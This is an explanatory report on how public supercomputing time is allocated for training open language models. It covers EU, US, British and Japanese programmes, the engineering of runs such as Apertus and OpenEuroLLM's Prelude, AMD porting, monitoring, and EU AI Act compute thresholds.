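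Recent rounds have selected roughly 80 projects. An award on Frontier is commonly several hundred thousand node hours, or a few million GPU hours at four GPUs per node. A physicist or climate scientist in the United States can therefore win about as much time as one winner of the EU's 2024 competition, on the same type of AMD chip as LUMI's. Language model projects have to compete with these projects on scientific merit. A team led by researchers at the University of Maryland and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen used Frontier to train Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters, to test a new way of applying more computation to hard questions. A panel of scientists is much better suited to assessing an experiment like that than to deciding whether a country needs its own chatbot.

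The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) spreads its resources much more thinly. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and several dozen companies and non-profits, which contributed computing time, models and data. The pilot supported hundreds of research and teaching projects, most of them far too small to pretrain a large model. In 2025 NSF invited proposals for an operations centre that would turn the pilot into a lasting service.

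In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for a single project to build open models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that makes the OLMo models and has a record of releasing its data and code, leads the project. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge would have barred the institute from leading a bid.

The Genesis Mission follows a third approach. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and told DOE to join its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and choose national challenges for AI to work on, whereas under INCITE researchers propose the questions. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed agreements to collaborate with DOE. Officials get more control over how the machines are used, and companies with the strongest models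 become partners in public research. The order does not require any of them to release open weights, so the mission may speed up science without producing more open models.

### Britain and Japan

Britain pools its public AI machines, chiefly Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge, in the AI Research Resource. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, handles most applications and reviews smaller requests more lightly. In January 2025 the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended expanding the resource at least twentyfold by 2030. It also proposed "programme directors", individual experts who could decide on their own to give large amounts of computing time quickly to projects of national importance.

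A programme director can do things that are hard for a committee, such as moving hours from a failing project to a promising one in the same month. But the director's judgement then replaces the panel's, which leaves unsuccessful applicants with little basis for appeal. Britain's Isambard-AI could in theory supply about 48 million GPU hours a year, so a run like Apertus's main one would take an eighth of a year's supply. It is unclear whether anybody has the mandate to commit that much to one project. Isambard-AI's early users worked mainly on science, health and AI safety, and no open general-purpose model of Apertus's size appears to have been trained on it.

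Japan uses both a public machine and rented ones. The national research institute AIST runs the public one, ABCI, which is open to universities and companies that pay for what they use. ABCI's third version opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. In 2023, AIST also reserved blocks of the previous version for groups that wanted to train large language models.

The economy ministry's GENIAC programme, which started in early 2024, instead subsidises the computing time that model builders rent from cloud companies. The first round supported ten teams for about six months, and later rounds supported 20 or more. First-round recipients included Fujitsu, the University of Tokyo, the National Institute of Informatics, and start-ups such as Sakana AI and Stockmark. The institute used the support to train a 172-billion-parameter model on about 2.1 trillion tokens, roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP,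 and released it at the end of 2024 with its training data and code.

GENIAC rents its chips from cloud companies, so it doesn't take supercomputer time from climate scientists and other researchers. Teams can also start sooner and choose newer hardware. But the government pays the cloud companies' margin, and when a round ends it owns no machine and employs no engineers. The six-month rounds let the ministry drop weak teams and add new ones, but they leave teams little time to recover from a bad training run.

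### Concentrating the hours or spreading them

The case for giving a few teams very large allocations rests on how models improve with compute. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that, to get the best model from the available compute, model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so four times the compute allows twice the parameters and twice the text. If four teams split an allocation equally, each can train a model with only half the parameters on half the text.

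At the scale of European budgets, whether an allocation is split among teams can decide whether a project is worth doing. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and was competitive with much better-funded models when it appeared. EUROPA's award, at the middle estimate of 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would cover a run of that size and leave room for experiments. If four teams shared it equally, each would have about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to train a comparable model.

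The main argument against is the risk of failure. AI Central objected that a single winner makes the whole European strategy depend on one consortium, with no fallback if EUROPA fails to deliver. A simple calculation shows when that risk is worth taking. Let V(C) be the value of a model trained with compute C, and let p be the chance that any one project succeeds. Suppose also that projects fail independently and that only the best resulting model matters. One project with the whole budget is then the better choice than four with a quarter each if

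V(C) / V(C/4) > [1 − (1 − p)^4] / p

| Chance that one project succeeds | How much more valuable the large model must be |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 11% |

If the team is experienced, a large model needs to be only slightly more useful than a small one to justify the risk, but if the project is as likely to fail as to succeed, the large model has to be nearly twice as useful. This supports a strict track-record requirement in a competition with one winner, and it explains why the 2024 competition combined a loose requirement with four winners.

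The result changes if the smaller models serve different users. A Latvian public office and a French bank don't choose between Tilde's model and Lingua Custodia's, so the values of the two models add up. One large project would then have to be more than four times as valuable as a small one to beat four small projects, whatever the chance of success. Much of the disagreement about concentration is about whether Europe needs one strong general model or several specialised ones. The Commission chose several in 2024 and one in 2026, although under the 24-language requirement the single winner is meant to serve many of the same users.

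The effect on other sciences is easier to measure. At four GPUs per node, 8 million GPU hours are 2 million node hours, as much as 32 average EuroHPC projects receive when the average includes projects that use no GPUs. One Regular Access call offered less than that, 6 to 7 million GPU hours, to all fields together. On JUPITER alone, however, 8 million GPU hours are less than 4% of a year's capacity. If EUROPA used 4,096 chips at a time, it would occupy about a sixth of the machine for less than three months. That would noticeably delay other projects but not stop them.

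The models released so far allow a rough test.

| Programme | How it distributed support | Open model it led to | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French grant to BigScience, 2021–22 | one project | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | at most 6 × 10^23 |
| Large AI Grand Challenge, 2024–25 | four companies | TildeOpen, 30 billion | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| GENIAC, first round, 2024 | ten teams | LLM-jp-3, 172 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
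| Swiss AI Initiative, 2023–25 | one main model, plus smaller projects | Apertus, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge, 2026– | one consortium | none yet | about 5.7 × 10^24 available |

Apertus, the largest run in the table, came from the programme that gave one team the most hours, which fits the case for concentrating compute on fewer teams. GENIAC is a partial counterexample, since it backed ten teams and one of them still used more compute than all four European winners of 2024 could have had together. Japan could support both many teams and a large run because its budget per team was larger. The number of winners therefore seems to matter less than whether each one gets enough compute for the model it proposed. In 2024 the Commission asked companies to outperform the state of the art, but its awards were too small for such a run in general-purpose AI. Asking for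 good specialised models would have been more realistic.

Five programmes are too few to prove much, and programmes that produced nothing are easy to overlook. None of the finished concentrated projects failed outright, although BigScience needed new chips to get past its early breakdowns. A team with one year and a fixed share of computing hours would find it harder to recover from similar problems.

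Officials can reduce the risk by funding teams in stages, without dividing the final award. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is doing this in a competition for new frontier AI companies. It gives up to ten teams as much as €3 million each to show that their approach works. Up to six then receive as much as €8 million each, and up to three reach a last stage worth up to €15.5 million each. A jury of researchers, investors and former staff from frontier laboratories decides after each stage who continues.

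At €3 per GPU hour, SPRIND's final-stage funding would buy about 5 million hours if a team spent all of it on computing. A centre could use the same structure to allocate supercomputer time. With 8 million GPU hours available, it could give five teams 200,000 each for trial models, then give the remaining 7 million to the team with the best measurements. The trials would use an eighth of the hours and take several months. The official would then choose on evidence from the actual machine, which the Commission did not have when it compared written proposals in the spring of 2026.

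### What the criteria reward

Applicants design their projects to fit the selection criteria, so the criteria shape the models that get built. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge set its threshold in parameters, so a team could meet it with a mixture-of-experts model trained on relatively little text. Such a model would be large to store and expensive to run without being especially capable. A threshold in FLOP or training tokens would be harder to meet with little training, and officials could check it against the supercomputer's usage records.

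A requirement for experience with models above 100 billion parameters is based on size, so it admits a company that trained a large mediocre model and excludes the developers of a very good 70-billion-parameter model. It also favours firms that could already afford big runs, the firms that need public computing time least. Domyn's Colosseum illustrates the problem. A winner with this experience is more likely to succeed, but also more likely to have built a similar model without public support.

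Having a company lead makes some sense, because a company is more likely than a university to maintain a model, support customers and raise further money. Sharka said that the expertise and infrastructure gained by building the model mattered even more than the model (Domyn). But that expertise will belong to Domyn, whose owners can sell it, while the Swiss students and engineers who trained Apertus can take theirs to whichever employer they choose.

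Language coverage is the criterion most clearly tied to a public purpose, because commercial developers have little reason to serve Maltese or Estonian well. But a requirement to cover 24 languages does not specify how well a model must handle each one, and AI Central argued that adding parameters cannot make up for a shortage of text in the smaller languages. The organisers could have set a minimum score for each language on tests chosen in advance. Tests for the smaller languages are much less developed than those for English, so the organisers would have had to spend some of the prize budget on writing them.

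Peer review rewards novelty and a well-argued plan, so it suits Huginn better than a 15-trillion-token run that carefully repeats known methods. A standing programme favours the institutions already in it, and a subsidy for rented chips favours teams that can start quickly. An official who mainly wants a widely usable open model could state that goal in the rules, score applicants on what they commit to release, and withhold some of the computing hours until they release it. Neither of the EU's competitions announced such a condition, even though the promise of openness was the main public justification for both.

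## Running a months-long training job on a shared machine

Training a large model is awkward on a shared supercomputer, which is designed for many shorter programs, because thousands of GPUs have to work in step for months. Every few seconds, each GPU computes part of a result, exchanges it with the others over the network and starts the next step with them. If a single GPU crashes or drops off the network, the whole job stops.

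The fullest public account of such a job is the paper on the Apertus runs that Coles and colleagues published in April 2026. Preparation started in 2024 and intensified early in 2025. Pretraining lasted from March to early August 2025, starting with the 70-billion-parameter model and followed by the 8-billion one. Some delays were unrelated to software. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling at the Swiss centre (CSCS), and the project competed with other priorities, such as work for the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly supercomputing award. Coles and colleagues conclude that a run of this size needs spare time in its schedule for such events.

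### Why rare faults become common

A fault that almost never appears on one server can be nearly certain on hundreds. If it strikes each server independently with probability p, the chance that it strikes at least one of n servers is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Coles and colleagues met a clear case of this during reinforcement learning, after pretraining. Programs on the same server picked their network ports at random, and sometimes two picked the same one and crashed. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% at small scale and roughly 78% on 256 servers. If each server independently has a 0.6% chance of a clash, the chance of at least one across 256 servers is 79%, so the fault was no worse on each server than before. A team testing on one server would see it about once in 170 launches and might dismiss it. On 256 servers, it would need four or five attempts, on average, to get a job running.

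This is why a successful test on a few servers is weak evidence that a full-scale run will work. A team therefore needs to run some large, short test jobs before the main one, even though they use up computing hours and wait a long time in the queue.

### Splitting a model across chips

The weights of Apertus 70B take up about 150 GB, more than the 96 GB of memory on each of Alps's GPUs. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, because the program also stores a correction for every weight and running averages of past corrections. Developers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work among GPUs.

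In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their corrections, which keeps the copies identical. The method is simple, but each group must have enough memory for the whole model.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer among several GPUs. The GPUs have to exchange partial results many times per step, so the method works best over the fast links inside one server. The Apertus team split each layer across four GPUs, the number in an Alps server.

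Pipeline parallelism assigns successive blocks of layers to different servers, like stations on an assembly line. Text moves through in small portions so that several servers can work at once. The later servers are idle until the first portion reaches them, and the earlier ones run out of work near the end of the step. Smaller portions shorten this idle time but add network traffic.

The number of GPUs is the product of the three:

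GPUs = copies of the model × GPUs per layer × pipeline stages

One copy of Apertus 70B needed at least 32 GPUs. Each layer was split across four GPUs, so a group of 32 had eight stages. With groups of that size, a run on 4,096 GPUs has 128 copies of the model. In the scaling test each step processed 16.8 million tokens, about 131,000 per copy, and took just under six seconds at the measured speed. For very long texts the team also split each text across GPUs.

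The team kept the four-way split of each layer throughout but changed the number of copies and stages between phases, partly to fit the number of servers available. This flexibility is valuable on a shared machine. *Training an LLM from scratch* (2025), a set of slides about a 7-billion-parameter model, describes how the number of available nodes rose and fell with demand from other users. The developers had to tune the settings to their particular cluster and needed many conversations with Nvidia to sort out problems in its training software.

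### Preparing the machine, the software and the data

CSCS could move servers between scientific platforms because it manages Alps through software called a versatile software-defined cluster. One layer of the software starts the servers and sorts them into groups. Another installs the services that each group needs, and a third provides what users see, such as the job scheduler. To reassign a server, staff change its label and reconfigure it, a process they still start by hand. The weather and climate platform keeps running during this process. The arrangement also let CSCS guarantee the Apertus run enough servers to continue when other high-priority work took up most of the machine.

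The machine-learning platform had two parts during the campaign. Training ran on Clariden, which had the GH200 chips. Data preparation and evaluation, which need less communication between servers, ran on Bristen, which had older A100s and ordinary processors. The split kept small jobs from taking up the newest chips.

Scientific centres traditionally install and maintain software for all their users. AI libraries change too quickly for that, so CSCS let the Apertus team bring its own software in containers, packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run. When a job starts, the centre's software connects the container to the machine's GPUs and network. With users bringing their own software, nobody can test every combination. Coles and colleagues list nine layers of software and hardware between the model and the disks, each with its own versions. CSCS therefore tests a sample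 of the most popular base packages for slowdowns. Each container was about 20 GB, and jobs started slowly when thousands of processes loaded one at once, until staff spread the file over many disks.

Converting the text into tokens was quick, at 51 to 72 million tokens per second on each node, depending on the settings. The whole dataset would have taken about 80 node hours at the slowest setting and took about 60 at the fastest, so tuning saved little. The load on the shared disks was the greater concern, and CSCS had to coordinate closely with the people running the conversion.

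The tokenised dataset filled 63 TB in about 2,800 files, or roughly four bytes per token. At full speed, 4,096 GPUs process about 3 million tokens a second, or only 12 MB of data. The trouble therefore probably came more from thousands of processes making small reads at the same moment, on disks shared with other users' programs, than from the volume of data. Moving the dataset to flash storage, which handles scattered reads much better, made the training speed far steadier. Some of the problems came back when the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model, even though that run used fewer servers. A smaller model processes text faster, so it reads data more often.

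Someone working on the project launched a large web crawl from inside CSCS, partly to check which websites had opted out of AI crawling. Internet providers raised alerts because the traffic looked like a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests overwhelms a site. The centre's connection, at 400 gigabits per second, is fast enough to burden a provider. If the providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, unrelated projects would have lost access to services they depended on. CSCS has since changed its procedures and monitoring. Other centres could avoid the problem with little effort by asking applicants whether they plan to crawl the web and from which network.

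### Faults in production

In the first production runs, the same model with the same settings trained at different speeds between jobs, mostly because of problems in the operating system, drivers, network and storage. The table lists faults that Coles and colleagues traced, apart from the network slowdown they fixed with their industry partners.

| Fault | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing error in the Linux kernel | Servers crashed during long jobs | Staff patched Nvidia's driver to avoid it |
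| Linux left copies of recently read files in GPU memory | Training ran out of memory | Staff cleared the copies before each job and admitted only servers with 90% of GPU memory free |
| A driver feature moved data into GPU memory automatically | Speed became unpredictable | Staff switched the feature off until Nvidia fixed it |
| Nvidia's runtime compiler crashed at random | Large jobs almost never started | The container got a newer version |
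| All GPUs kept compiled code in one place on shared storage | Jobs sometimes crashed | Each server kept its own copy |
| Two network components had mismatched versions | Communication was unstable and restarts were slow | The team used versions tested together |

Careful administration can delay fixes. A developer had reported and corrected the kernel error in 2022, but the newest kernel that had passed the centre's checks in 2025 still contained it. Centres update slowly because a new kernel can break other users' programs. The workaround in the driver avoided replacing the kernel on a machine that weather forecasters also use.

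Two of the memory faults arose because the GH200 lets its processor and GPU share memory, a fairly new design when Alps opened. Teams that want the newest chips have to expect faults nobody has seen before. JUPITER also uses the GH200, so teams there can start from the Swiss fixes, several of which are now in the standard drivers and libraries.

Some changes made the run faster. An Nvidia setting let each chip slow its memory and use the saved power for calculation, which suits training because it depends more on arithmetic than on reading memory. The team also merged many small network messages into fewer large ones, since each message has a fixed delay regardless of its size. Training on 4,096 GPUs also required fixing an error in the training program, which computed some of the corrections to the model late. The corrections grew until they threatened the run.

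Coles and colleagues show the combined effect of the fixes in a chart of the 70B model's speed on 2,048 GPUs. Before the fixes, the speed swung widely and the job restarted often, mainly because of slow file storage and the automatic movement of data into GPU memory. Afterwards the speed was steady except for regular dips, when the program saved its state or cleared unused memory, and small irregular dips caused by other users' traffic. They don't give an overall percentage for the gain. One fairly direct benefit is that a team with a steady speed can calculate when its job will finish and whether its hours will last.

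### How often to save

When a job fails, all work since the last checkpoint is lost. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes time away from training. If a save takes C minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and the program saves every τ minutes, the share of time lost is about

lost time ≈ C/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The other is the repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

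τ = √(2 × C × M)

The Apertus team set its save schedule with the Young–Daly formula, which estimates the interval that loses the least time to saving and repeated work. If a save takes 5 minutes and a failure comes every 10 hours (600 minutes), the best interval is √(2 × 5 × 600), or about 77 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take about 6.5% of the time, 13% in all.

| Time to save | Average time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
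|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 hours | 77 minutes | 13% |
| 5 minutes | 5 hours | 55 minutes | 18% |
| 5 minutes | 40 hours | 155 minutes | 6% |
| 30 seconds | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 4% |

Doubling the number of servers roughly halves the time between failures, as in the first two rows. On a run of 6 million GPU hours, cutting losses from 13% to 4% would free about 540,000 hours, worth about €600,000 at JUPITER's estimated cost. Fast checkpoint saving is therefore well worth some engineering time.

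The Apertus program saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, which at full speed on 4,096 GPUs is about 24 minutes, the interval in the last row. The team could save this often because the program wrote checkpoints in the background, so each save slowed training only slightly. C in the formula is the time each save adds to training, which can be much shorter than the time the disks take to finish writing. The checkpoints went to ordinary disks, which are slower than flash storage but cheap, large and well suited to long, continuous writes. This kept the flash storage free for reading text.

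The formula leaves out restart time. The program has to load its container, read the checkpoint and compile code before training resumes. If that takes 20 minutes and the job fails every 10 hours, restarts take up another 3% of the job's time.

#### Time limits and queues

A job that reaches its time limit need not lose any work. Slurm, the widely used scheduler on Alps, sent a warning signal to each Apertus job in time for a last save. The team had already queued the next job under the same name, with a setting that allows only one job of that name to run at a time. The next job could then start as soon as the previous one ended, and the two could never run together and overwrite each other's files.

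A training job has to restart even after a planned stop, so short time limits waste computing time. With a 20-minute restart, a job limited to 24 hours loses 1.4% of its time and one limited to 6 hours loses 5.6%. *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe* (Martins, 2025), a EuroHPC Summit talk about the EuroLLM models, lists queues, frequent restarts forced by short limits, and communication faults between nodes among the project's problems. A centre can avoid much of the lost time by extending the limit for a few large projects, as CSCS did, but the longer jobs also block the queue for longer, so other users have to wait.

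Waiting in the queue uses no GPU hours, but it can still delay a model by months. In its public diary of training TildeOpen on LUMI, Tilde (2025) wrote on 12 May 2025 that the first trillion tokens had taken longer than expected because of bug fixes and waiting for GPUs. It reported the second trillion complete on 16 July, nine weeks later. Tilde's award covered 12 months, so time spent in the queue left less time for training.

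### OpenEuroLLM across several centres

Some teams have to work on several machines because no single centre can give them all the hours they need. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, is building open models for the EU's languages and is separate from the EuroLLM project. In December 2025, it announced a grant of over 10 million GPU hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). It described itself as the first AI project to receive "strategic access" across several EuroHPC centres.

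One pretraining run normally stays on one machine, because its GPUs exchange results every few seconds and the connections between cities are far slower than a supercomputer's own network. OpenEuroLLM's largest model so far has 32 billion parameters. In its *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, Thomas van Osch guides readers through the process. He leads the consortium's supercomputing work at the Dutch centre SURF and also has the title "model babysitter". His route starts in Amsterdam and visits the four machines, in Kajaani, Barcelona, Bologna and Jülich. The 32B run is the eighth of 17 stops, after data preparation, scaling experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model and a synthetic data project. Later stops cover monitoring the run, dealing with a rising loss (the model's prediction error), a final phase of training and the fine-tuning stages.

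The choice of machine matters greatly for a model of that size. If it were dense and read 10 trillion tokens, training would take

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP

At the 66 TFLOP/s per GPU that EngGPT2's developers reached on A100s, the run would need about 8 million GPU hours, most of the grant. At 200 TFLOP/s per chip on JUPITER's GH200s, it would need 2.7 million. When a grant gives one total of GPU hours for four machines, the amount of training it allows can therefore vary threefold depending on which machines are used.

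#### Moving software and data

A team working at several centres has to copy its data to each one before work can begin there. In *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets*, Oepen, Bañón and colleagues recorded about 110 TB of training data on LUMI and expected to copy them to other centres. One copy takes about a day over a connection that sustains 10 gigabits per second, and about ten days at a tenth of that speed. The team then has to confirm that no file changed during the transfer. By March 2026 the consortium had copies on several EuroHPC machines, according to OpenEuroLLM (2026).

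The software differs too. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), a study of AI training on machines shared with other jobs, used release 13 of Nvidia's CUDA software on Alps and JUPITER, release 12.4 on Leonardo and AMD's own software on LUMI. The library that handles communication between GPUs also came in different versions. The Apertus team had trouble with mismatched versions on one machine, and a project on four has many more combinations to check. OpenEuroLLM spent part of its first year writing training and evaluation software that runs on all of them. The Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM* presents this as a way to avoid depending on one cluster. When one machine closes to new projects, the team can move its next run to another.

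#### The 9B model as a rehearsal

The consortium's first official model, Prelude 9B, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. According to the OpenEuroLLM model card, each layer was split across four GPUs, with no pipeline parallelism. One server could therefore hold a full copy of the model, and the job ran 256 copies in parallel. This is much easier to operate than the Apertus setup, in which each copy needed eight servers.

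At EngGPT2's speed, the run would have taken roughly 2 million GPU hours, or about three months on 1,024 GPUs. The program saved its state every 2,400 steps, or about every four hours. A failure would lose two hours of work on average, or about 2,000 GPU hours. By the Young–Daly formula, if each save takes 5 minutes, a four-hour interval is best only if failures come about every four days. That failure rate is plausible for a quarter as many GPUs as Apertus used, on a machine that engineers had known for several years. Saving less often also limits the storage needed for checkpoints, of which the full run has nearly 500. The consortium has published intermediate checkpoints for researchers studying how the model learned.

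OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* links to live public records of training speed and loss, along with the data and the configuration files. Publishing these takes the team very little work and lets an official check a project's progress without waiting for a report.

### Training on AMD chips

LUMI uses AMD chips, as will Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI. Developers first wrote most AI software for Nvidia's chips, using Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. PyTorch, which most developers use to write their models, also works with ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA. The work needed to move a program to AMD chips therefore depends mostly on how much hand-written CUDA code it contains.

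FinGPT, a family of Finnish language models from 2023, came early enough to need a good deal of work. As *FinGPT* (2023) describes, the developers took Megatron-DeepSpeed, the program that BigScience had used for BLOOM, and changed its code, including its fast CUDA routines, so that it ran on LUMI. They trained on up to 192 servers. Another team moved the same program to Frontier, which has the same type of chip, and listed the steps in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023):

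- It converted the CUDA routines into HIP, AMD's similar programming language.
- DeepSpeed normally compiles some of its code when a job starts. This failed on AMD's software, so the team compiled everything in advance.
- It changed the way the GPUs find each other at the start of a job, to suit Frontier's scheduler.
- AMD's developers helped it obtain versions of essential Nvidia libraries, such as the one for low-precision arithmetic, and it adapted a fast routine for attention.

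Later projects could reuse such work. The Allen Institute for AI trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model both on up to 256 LUMI servers, which use AMD chips, and on 27 servers with Nvidia A100s. *OLMo* (2024) reports nearly identical test results after 2 trillion tokens, so the change of chip did not harm the model. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) reports that LUMI's network was more than sufficient for training Poro, a Finnish-English model with 34 billion parameters.

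Small training jobs now need almost no extra work to run on LUMI's AMD chips. In Root.cz's *Trénování jazykových modelů na evropském superpočítači LUMI* (November 2026), a Czech entrepreneur describes 237 fine-tuning runs on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. He got 5,000 GPU hours through Playground, and EuroHPC JU approved his application within the promised two days. He had written the training program on a laptop with an Apple chip, and it ran on LUMI without one extra line for AMD. PyTorch's AMD version keeps the name "cuda" for the device. He had avoided custom routines, however, and warned that these arrive late on AMD or never. Routines written for Nvidia often assume that the chip handles threads in groups of 32, whereas AMD's chips use groups of 64. LUMI's chips also lack the 8-bit number format that newer ones use to speed up training. His worst estimate was for storage, where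 he asked for 3 TB and used 7.5 TB.

#### The cost in speed

Training software that works on LUMI may still run slowly. LUMI's chip, the AMD MI250X, has a peak speed of about 383 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, compared with 312 for the Nvidia A100. *Democratizing AI* (2025) compiled benchmarks in which training programs reached 22–32% of peak speed on MI250X chips, while one reached 52% on A100s. The best AMD result was therefore about 122 TFLOP/s per chip, compared with 163 for the A100. The largest test, on 16,384 AMD chips, reached the lowest share of peak speed.

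Some real runs on LUMI get close to the best benchmark. In 2025 OpenEuroLLM and a partner project used it to train 38 small models, each with 2.15 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) gives a budget of about 3,000 GPU hours, which must be per model, since no chip is fast enough to train all 38 within that budget. That implies about 119 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 31% of peak. TildeOpen, with 30 billion parameters, averaged only about 50 TFLOP/s per GPU if it used all the GPU hours it was awarded, though that figure includes tests and lost work.

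Raising TildeOpen's average from 50 to 80 TFLOP/s would have cut its run from 2 million GPU hours to 1.25 million. At €0.80 per GPU hour, the saving is worth €600,000, enough to pay seven engineers €80,000 each for a year. Tuning a program for AMD's chips is worthwhile before a large pretraining run, but a small company doing some fine-tuning can skip it.

Applicants also need to check whether a document counts GPUs as whole chips or half chips. Each MI250X chip has two halves that software treats as separate GPUs, so a LUMI server with four chips appears to have eight GPUs. The 1,536 GPUs in FinGPT's largest runs were the halves of 768 chips. A team that confuses the two counts will request half or twice the GPU-hours it needs.

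### Signs that a run is going wrong

Engineers watch a run mainly through its speed and its loss. The loss is the average error in the model's predictions, calculated as

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

for a text of T tokens. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%. It falls quickly at first and then very slowly, with a lot of small noise. The table gives the usual signs of trouble.

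| Sign | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Short dips in speed at regular intervals | Saving, or clearing memory | None |
| Identical jobs run at different speeds | Other users' traffic, or a faulty server | Test the servers and move the data to faster storage |
| Jobs fail at launch, more often on more servers | A rare fault on every server | Find the smallest job that fails and update the software |
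| Loss jumps and soon recovers | An odd batch of text | Record it and continue |
| Loss rises and stays high | Damaged data, a bad setting or too coarse a number format | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Corrections to the weights keep growing | Instability or a software error | Investigate before the loss rises |

The loss is likely to go up, even if training is healthy, when the data mixture shifts towards languages the model knows less well. Tilde's developers, for example, alternated between giving all languages equal weight and following their natural proportions in the data, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). An engineer on night duty needs a list of such planned changes to tell an expected rise from a fault.

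The average loss can also hide a problem in a single language. If Maltese makes up 0.5% of the text and the model's loss on Maltese doubles from 2 to 4, the overall loss rises by only 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. For this reason, OpenEuroLLM had every Prelude checkpoint complete four simple sentences, such as one about the capital of France, in each of the 36 target languages. People who read the languages can spot nonsense in the 144 results within minutes. The test is too simple to measure quality, and the consortium uses separate benchmarks for that.

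Some errors give no sign during training. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3, mentions a subtle bug in tensor parallelism that quietly spoiled the training. The developers of Soofi S, a German model trained on Deutsche Telekom's cloud, accidentally included questions from a science test in the training data. Its score on that test rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, which looked like ordinary progress, and nobody noticed the mistake until outsiders searched the published data (The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026)). The team now compares its training text with the test questions automatically. This check takes so little computing that any project could run it before training starts.

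CSCS is building tools to catch the faults that do leave a trace. One gives users a simple score for how fully their program uses the GPUs, so that they can correct a poor set-up before a large run. Another tests the servers at the start of a job and cancels it if any of them behaves oddly, so that the job doesn't use up hours before failing. The centre is also assembling measurements, such as temperatures and network errors, that its engineers can compare with a sudden loss of speed. During the Apertus runs, the engineers often had to gather this information from scratch under a deadline.

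The easiest sign to miss is a budget that is being used too fast. Suppose a team has 8.8 million GPU hours, the realistic estimate for Apertus, to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If it trains at the slower rate that the Apertus 1.5 team recorded, 750,000 hours per trillion tokens, it will have used 2.25 million hours after 3 trillion tokens. The remaining 6.55 million hours will cover only 8.7 trillion more, so training will stop at about 11.7 trillion. Like many developers, the Prelude team planned to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) over the last fifth of the run, which improves the finished model. To do the same, this team would have to start at about 9.4 trillion tokens. If it notices the shortfall later than that, it will have to shorten this phase or ask the centre for more hours, which the centre has probably promised to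 someone else by then.

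## Legal duties and safety checks for models trained on public machines

Developers who publish a model fall under the EU's AI Act, whoever paid for the computing time. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include nearly every large language model, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. The duties fall on the model's "provider", not on the centre that supplied the machine. Some researchers argue that suppliers of computing power should also check what their users do, and public centres already do some of this checking.

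### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. A specialised model, such as one that only transcribes speech, does not qualify even if it exceeds this compute threshold, while a model below the threshold can qualify if it handles a wide enough range of tasks.

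A second line, at 10^25 FLOP, brings heavier duties. The table shows where some European projects stand.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of OpenEuroLLM's 38 small models | 1.3 × 10^21 | no | no |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | no | no |
| TildeOpen, 30 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10^23 | yes | no |
| Prelude 9B | about 5 × 10^23 | yes | no |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | yes | no |
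| Dense model of 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | yes | yes |

Most serious attempts to train an open language model on a public supercomputer will therefore fall under the basic duties, and very few will come near the higher threshold.

### Who the provider is

A provider is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a download counts as placing it on the market, even from outside the EU, so the Swiss developers of Apertus have to comply too. Hosting the files does not make a site such as Hugging Face the provider.

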